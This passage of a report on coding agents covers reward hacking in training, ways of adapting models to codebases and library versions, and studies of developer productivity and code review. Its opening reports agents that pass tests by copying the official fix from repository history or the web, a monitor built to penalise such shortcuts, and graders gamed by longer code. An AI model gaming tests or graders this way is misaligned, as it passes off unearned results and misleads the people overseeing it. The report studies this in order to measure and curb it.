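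Agents can also pass the tests by finding the official fix in the repository's history or online. The Qwen Team deleted later commits and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still looked for copies of the solution in 4.3% of training attempts. Those attempts passed more often than average (72% against 60%), so training rewarded this behaviour.

The team then added a monitor that reads each attempt's commands and lowers the reward for suspicious ones, such as opening the original pull request. Another model regularly checks recent attempts for new tricks for the monitor to flag. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, and the share it passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%.

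These figures add up to a total pass rate of 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A leaderboard based only on test results would have ranked the cheating model higher. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it seems, because the same monitor was used in both training and evaluation, and any tricks it didn't detect weren't counted.

Even a perfect set of tests doesn't measure how easy code is to maintain, so a patch that copies an existing function earns the same reward as one that reuses it. This may partly explain why many of Claude 4 Opus's patches in METR's study passed the tests but failed on style or the project's standards.

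A model can grade quality as well, but agents learn to exploit that too. When the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages and had another model grade the code and screenshots, the code grew longer because length raised the grade. A grader that clicked through the running page avoided this problem and gave better results. Reviewers of a large codebase have no equally convenient test, since poor structure may cause trouble only when someone changes the code months later.

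### Training an agent to use a debugger

Without special training, agents rarely choose to use a debugger. In SWE-PDB, which they presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2026, Liu, Hu and Xia trained models to fix bugs with Python's debugger, pdb. According to Magnuson and colleagues, the models seldom inspected the running program before training, but afterwards they used the debugger much more effectively and performed significantly better.

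So models neglect debuggers at least partly out of habit, which training can change. Debuggers still may not be the best tool to train on, because practice at fixing bugs probably helps an agent with a shell too. In the search experiment by Lasbordes and colleagues, separate training for each tool nearly eliminated the advantage of search by meaning over grep in finding files, and the same could happen to a debugger's advantage over a shell. To find out, researchers would have to train one model with a debugger and another with a shell for equally long and compare their repairs.

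### Adapting to one codebase or version

Unlike general skill, knowledge of a particular codebase or release is useful in few places and soon goes out of date. Gu and colleagues proposed several alternatives that require fewer resources than retraining a model on everything, and other researchers have tried editing single facts in a model.

| Method | What it stores | Cost of an update | What may be lost |
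|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fine-tuning | New weights, or an add-on to them | A training run per codebase or release | Skills that the new data doesn't exercise |
| Test-time training | The same, for the job at hand | A short training run before the job | The same, until the add-on is removed |
| Prefix tuning | Learned vectors placed before the input | A short training run per version | Nothing in the model itself |
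| Knowledge editing | Changed weights for one fact | Seconds per fact in a small model | Unrelated knowledge |
| Persistent memory | Notes outside the model | Writing and checking a note | Nothing in the model, but a bad note can mislead it |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. To save money, developers often use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is a table of weights, the model uses

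W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where A and B are much smaller tables, r is their shorter side and α is a fixed scaling number. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together have 32,768, which is less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

*Code2LoRA* (2026) compares a small model with and without a separate adapter for each of 389 repositories. In the median repository, 62.5% of answers exactly matched the expected code with an adapter, compared with 30.7% without one. However, the adapter made the model worse in 41 repositories, mostly because they had too little code to learn from.

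Code2LoRA's own method avoids a training run for each repository. It condenses the repository into 2,048 numbers, and a second network, trained on 409 repositories, turns them into an adapter. The results varied less between repositories, since a project with little code could benefit from patterns learned from other repositories.

The separate adapters are a simple test of what Gu and colleagues meant by test-time training, which is training a model on a narrow set of examples close to its current task. In their full proposal, the system would generate practice problems from the codebase, check them with a compiler, and also learn from the agent's successes and failures. There seems to be no good evidence yet that this works for a coding agent in a large codebase.

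Prefix tuning and prompt tuning leave the model's weights unchanged and instead train a few vectors that the system places in front of the input, where they influence the model much as an instruction would. Prompt tuning adds them only to the input, while prefix tuning adds them at every layer of the network. Twenty vectors of 2,048 numbers each come to about 41,000 numbers, so a company could keep one set for PyTorch 1.8 and another for 1.9 and load whichever a project needs.

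This would especially suit projects that pin their library versions, but it is still a conjecture. Gu and colleagues based it on results from other tasks, and nobody appears to have published a test with a separate prefix for each library release.

### Editing or removing a single fact

Knowledge editing is meant to change one piece of a model's knowledge, such as the name of a deprecated function, without disturbing the rest. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten editing methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. Where a model wrote a deprecated call in real code, such as `torch.svd`, they edited the model to write `torch.linalg.svd` instead.

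AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that changes more in the layers that matter most, taught the new names best. But it also altered about half of the model's answers to unrelated questions. Lin and colleagues then excluded the layers that seemed to hold general knowledge about APIs, which removed much of the damage. They also tested a simple program, ReplaceAPI, that looks for old names in the model's output, substitutes the new ones and has the model continue from there. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder:

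| Method | New name in the same code | In reworded code | In different code | Right name on unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA with excluded layers | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

An edit took about four seconds on a single graphics card. The edited model could then write the new name directly, whereas ReplaceAPI has to check every output and sometimes call the model again.

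Lin and colleagues also argue that editing teaches a model a function's correct parameters as well as its name. In the code used for the edit, one edited model wrote the whole line exactly as the original programmer had in 63.9% of cases, compared with 22.8% for ReplaceAPI. In different code that needed the same function, the figures were 21.4% and 22.8%, and ReplaceAPI was also slightly ahead for the other two models. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a line can be correct without being identical, but the edits still seem to have taught the models a particular line more than how to use the function in general.

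Unlearning aims only to stop a model from writing the old call, and leaves open what it writes instead. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must check whether an object is close enough to its goal. Of five completions, one used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement and three took other approaches. An edit that always pushes the model towards the replacement would discourage those other approaches, some of which may be good.

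Liu and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on three small models. Gradient Difference struck the best balance between suppressing old calls and preserving other abilities. It trains the model away from examples of the old call while continuing to train it on examples it should keep. Harsher methods suppressed the old calls but damaged other abilities, and gentler ones left more of the old calls in place. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (Tran, 2026) combines unlearning with training on the correct replacement, and reports fewer deprecated calls and more correct replacements without a loss of general coding ability.

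Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were much harder to unlearn. These are the changes a model most needs to learn about, because its training data can't have included them.

A more basic problem with both methods is that a project pinned to an old release may need the call that an edit removes. A model taught to prefer the newest function everywhere still ignores which version the project uses. Separate adapters or prefixes could avoid this, and so can documentation that comes with the installed package.

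### Keeping the experience outside the model

Gu and colleagues also suggested a growing memory bank of code, documentation and past attempts. Researchers have since tested this idea in environment setup. Zhou and colleagues designed the collection of past repairs that raised SetupX's score from 82% to 92% as a persistent memory that is updated with use. Each entry contains an error, an explanation, commands that fix the error, and a record of how often the entry has helped. The next time the agent requests advice, a model first checks whether the previous advice worked and updates the record.

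To rank the entries, SetupX calculates

score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × b

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the current problem. For entries tried at least five times, the factor b is 1.5 if they worked at least 20% of the time and 0.6 if they worked less than 10% of the time. In all other cases, b is 1. A repair with a similarity of 0.80 that worked in six of ten attempts scores 0.80 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 1.92. A closer match, with a similarity of 0.90 but no successes in ten attempts, scores 0.90 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.54. A model then reads the ten highest-scoring entries and picks up to three.

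This kind of memory suits setup well, because the same errors recur in many projects and the agent soon finds out whether a repair worked. A note about how a company likes its code organized is harder to evaluate, because the agent may not find out that it was wrong until a reviewer objects weeks later.

### Does the model itself need to keep learning?

In continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights as it works, much as an engineer gets to know a codebase over the years. Gu and colleagues call quick adaptation to unfamiliar tasks one of the big unsolved challenges for language models. They cite DreamCoder as a system that can do this. It solves problems by writing programs and builds its own collection of useful concepts, but only in toy domains.

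One argument for continual learning is that notes and search help only if the agent uses them. Cipollone and colleagues pointed out that an agent that doesn't know a function has changed has no reason to look it up. Knowledge in the weights is available without a search. Some knowledge is also hard to write down, such as a maintainer's sense of which shortcut will cause trouble later.

The case for relying on context and retrieval is mostly practical. Written notes can be cheap. Vercel's 8-kilobyte index of the Next.js documentation is roughly 2,000 tokens, and keeping it in context for a fifty-turn task costs about five cents at Claude Fable 5.1's prices. Engineers can read, correct or delete a note, but it is hard to see everything that a change to the weights has done. One model can serve two projects on different releases if each supplies its own documentation. Notes also still work when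 a company switches models, while an adapter made for the old weights would need retraining.

The two approaches can also work together. *ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to follow updated documentation in its prompt more reliably, especially where the documentation contradicts what the model remembers. The training teaches the model only how to use the documentation, so the facts stay in text that anyone can update.

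AI companies can also improve their models more slowly, by collecting feedback from users and training the next version on it. The Qwen Team analysed 125,528 sessions in which its company's engineers worked with a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' replies expressed dissatisfaction. Just 3.5% expressed approval, since people who are satisfied usually ask for the next thing instead. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. But each new version will still know little about libraries released shortly before it.

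For library changes, the evidence now favours documentation and retrieval, which have worked with strong agents. The editing and unlearning experiments used models with at most 3 billion weights and often damaged other knowledge. For large private codebases, it is still unclear whether training or retrieval works better. Code2LoRA's adapters roughly doubled a small model's accuracy compared with the same model without an adapter. To choose between the two approaches, a company would also need to know how the adapters compare with a strong agent that can search the code and keep notes.

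## How much of the remaining human work do these limits explain?

Benchmarks can test whether agents struggle with a debugger, a large repository or a new library release, but they can't show how much of engineers' working time each problem takes, because researchers choose the tasks and write the instructions. Studies of people at work come closer to showing this, though few record why an agent failed or why a person stepped in.

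### What agents finish on their own

OpenAI tracks how often agents complete the work that its researchers hand them without further help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work:

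| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

The rates for answering questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study. It also includes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall success rate considerably even if the agents did not improve. For example, if a team's agents consistently complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of these tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

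Code that serves models has to run fast on many machines at once, and it probably belongs to a large private codebase with its own libraries. All three limits could apply to it, but it would be hard to write even without them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists more general failures: poor research judgment, poor software quality, weak planning of experiments, and work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction.

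Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

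Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and little of this work resembles software engineering. But little of it seems to involve a large codebase or a changing library either, so the models' failures must have other causes.

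### How much time developers save

In early 2025, AI slowed some experienced developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then calculated

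S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers expected an S of −24% and after the trial believed it had been −20%, but the measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them may therefore be very inaccurate.

METR's follow-up (2026) began in August 2025 and used newer tools. For ten of the original developers, S was −18% (−38% to +9%), and for 47 new ones it was −4% (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld certain tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI probably helps most with the withheld tasks, so the true speedup was probably larger. Today's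 models are also much stronger than those in either trial.

Estimates that don't require anyone to work without AI tend instead to overstate the time saved. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who might have an agent build an interactive dashboard. If the researcher would never have built it by hand, AI didn't save the days that would have taken. Epoch AI makes the same point about code that would have been too expensive to write without AI. METR (2026) also used a model to compare the time seven of its staff spent on tasks with the time those tasks would have taken without AI. The savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

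### From more code to more software

Finishing programming tasks faster does not always lead to more released software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

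| Measure | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A single stage with equal weights would look like this:

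Y = (½Xʳ + ½Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort and Y is the result, and all three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of X can make up for a lack of H. The researchers' estimates fit a σ of 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y only to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. X and H are weighted equally here for illustration, and the full model chains several stages together, but the example shows how human effort can limit the benefit of abundant code.

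However, human effort at the later stages may not explain the whole pattern. The steepest drop is between lines of code and files changed, before anyone reviews a pull request, so some of the additional code may be longer than it needs to be. That possibility also casts doubt on a calculation by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

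Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them. Perhaps many also do things nobody needs, which better programming would not fix. The study leaves out companies' internal software, which a manager has usually requested.

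### Who reviews the extra code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

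AI probably accounts for only part of the doubling. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted changes that affected colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, more than half of which came from continued use rather than initial adoption.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped by reviewing differently:

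| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. Review was clearly a bottleneck, and the company got around it partly by having people review less.

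The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Maintainers in METR's earlier study rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the tests, and less careful review could let such patches through.

### Old code gains less

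The best evidence from real work that large codebases limit AI comes from the same company, whose oldest code is a Ruby core from 2012. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44%. In older ones, output rose by 12%, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

Age is not the same as size, though. He and colleagues point out that the newer repositories also use more modern technology. Older systems may also have more unwritten rules, outdated libraries and cautious reviewers. He and colleagues see a similar pattern in the 2025 trial that found a slowdown in mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. But that trial tested AI with developers who knew their projects unusually well, so it had less knowledge of the code to add.

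The evidence on tools is thinner. OpenAI presumably gives its own agents better access to its systems than most companies could, yet the agents failed at three quarters of the serving tasks. Access evidently isn't enough for that kind of work. It may matter more at companies like XITASO, where product owners complained that their AI tools couldn't connect to other systems.

None of these studies measured how much time engineers spend on library changes. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that maintenance work, including dependency updates, grew about as fast as pull requests overall. If changing libraries were an unusually strong obstacle, maintenance might have grown more slowly. But maintenance also includes tests, documentation and cleanup, and growth in those could hide slow progress on upgrades.

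### Unclear specifications

Some tasks go wrong because the instructions leave out something important. For example, the owners of the Django site who want sign-in by email address may not think to mention that some couples share an address. An agent that does exactly what the owners asked could lock those couples out.

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, use the term "specification overfitting" for a program that matches its written description but doesn't solve the actual problem. They argue that as AI gets better at producing code, people depend more on complete and correct descriptions of what they want. An experienced developer might notice a contradiction in a request and ask about it. An AI system may instead turn one reading of an ambiguous request into code, tests and documentation that agree with each other, so the tests would pass even if that reading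 were wrong.

Agents can ask questions too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it advised developers to let the model interview them before starting a week-long task, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI. Newer models aren't always better at working out what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with this, though he is summarizing early reactions rather than measured results.

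Benchmark results are more direct evidence that specifications matter. GPT-5 solved far fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks without the requirements that Deng and colleagues added, though strict tests caused part of that drop. Nobody has measured how many failures in ordinary work a clearer request would have prevented.

### Judgment and responsibility

Even a perfect specification doesn't show that a program is worth building. OpenAI's researchers say they are better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. Those who work on safety and later stages of training credited people with every main idea behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while models helped carry the ideas out. The researchers may overrate their own part, but Epoch's graders saw a similar weakness when models kept to existing ideas and first attempts.

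Responsibility is a different kind of obstacle because it concerns who answers for a decision rather than who makes the best one. Kohl and Carro (2026) warn of "accountability collapse" in *When Code Becomes Abundant*. They imagine a financial firm whose AI rewrites its risk software every week. After a $50 million loss, the firm can recreate the program that caused it, but later versions have overwritten the instructions and human decisions that shaped the program, so nobody can explain why it behaved as it did or say who should answer for it.

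The firm could prevent much of this by keeping a log of its instructions and decisions with the code, as Kohl and Carro recommend. But somebody must still accept the risk of releasing the software. That doesn't require reading every line, since the company with the doubled output merged many changes that no person had reviewed. The rules are stricter in safety-regulated fields, and a better model alone doesn't change them.

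### Will better models take over the rest?

One view is that these tasks will follow programming and be done by models too. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, though changes in delegation may explain some of the increase. Troubleshooting is already shifting to models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that fewer of the company's researchers now ask colleagues for help on an internal channel, and that one team has ended its human-staffed support sessions.

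Judgment is showing early signs of the same change. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said Fable 5 had judgment and taste that earlier models lacked, though he was praising his own company's product. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

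Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026), in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, take this view furthest. In their scenario, companies write down their engineering process as instructions that agents can carry out, and the agents build and update software directly from users' requests. People maintain the instructions and handle the cases the agents pass on. Three of the four industry practitioners they interviewed rated this scenario fully plausible, and the other doubted it because engineers know things they can't put into words. However, three of the four hold jobs devoted to AI.

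The opposing view is that writing code was never the hard part. Sirqueira and Faciroli base this view on the computer scientist Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental complexity, which comes from the tools and methods of programming, and essential complexity, which comes from the problem itself, such as conflicting rules about who may open an account. Better tools remove only accidental complexity.

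Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. If writing code takes 30% of the hours in a project, eliminating it makes the project only 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, times faster. A much larger gain requires speeding up the rest of the work too. But Brooks's distinction doesn't rule out a model working on the essential part, by interviewing users or noticing that two rules conflict. The argument is therefore better at explaining why faster programming has had limited effects to date than at showing where automation must stop. OpenAI reported in September that agents were doing more at every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

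To find out whether past gains came from better models or from people learning to use them, He and colleagues checked whether output jumped after the release of new Claude models. As a control, they repeated the calculation for August 2025, when there was no release, and found an effect just as large. Developers were using AI more heavily every month, so the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

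### Why the causes have no fixed shares

The causes of the remaining human work also overlap. In the earlier example of couples who share an email address, the owners could have prevented the mistake by mentioning these couples, or the agent could have prevented it by querying the database for duplicate addresses. The same fix would therefore count in full as a benefit of both a clearer specification and a better grasp of the system. If a reviewer catches the problem, that work adds to the time spent on review, although the need for it arose earlier.

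In other cases, removing one obstacle does little because another remains. Suppose that unclear instructions spoil 40% of an agent's tasks, and that poor understanding of the codebase independently spoils 40%. The agent then completes 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of its tasks. Solving either problem alone raises this to 60%, a gain of 24 points, while solving both raises it to 100%, a gain of 64. The two separate gains add up to only 48 points, and the other 16 are gained only when both problems are solved.

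So even perfect records of every failure would not yield a single figure for the share of the remaining work that the three limits explain. The studies lack such records and instead count finished tasks, hours, pull requests and releases. They count an hour that an engineer spends correcting an agent's patch the same way whether the agent missed a convention, used an outdated call or misunderstood the request.
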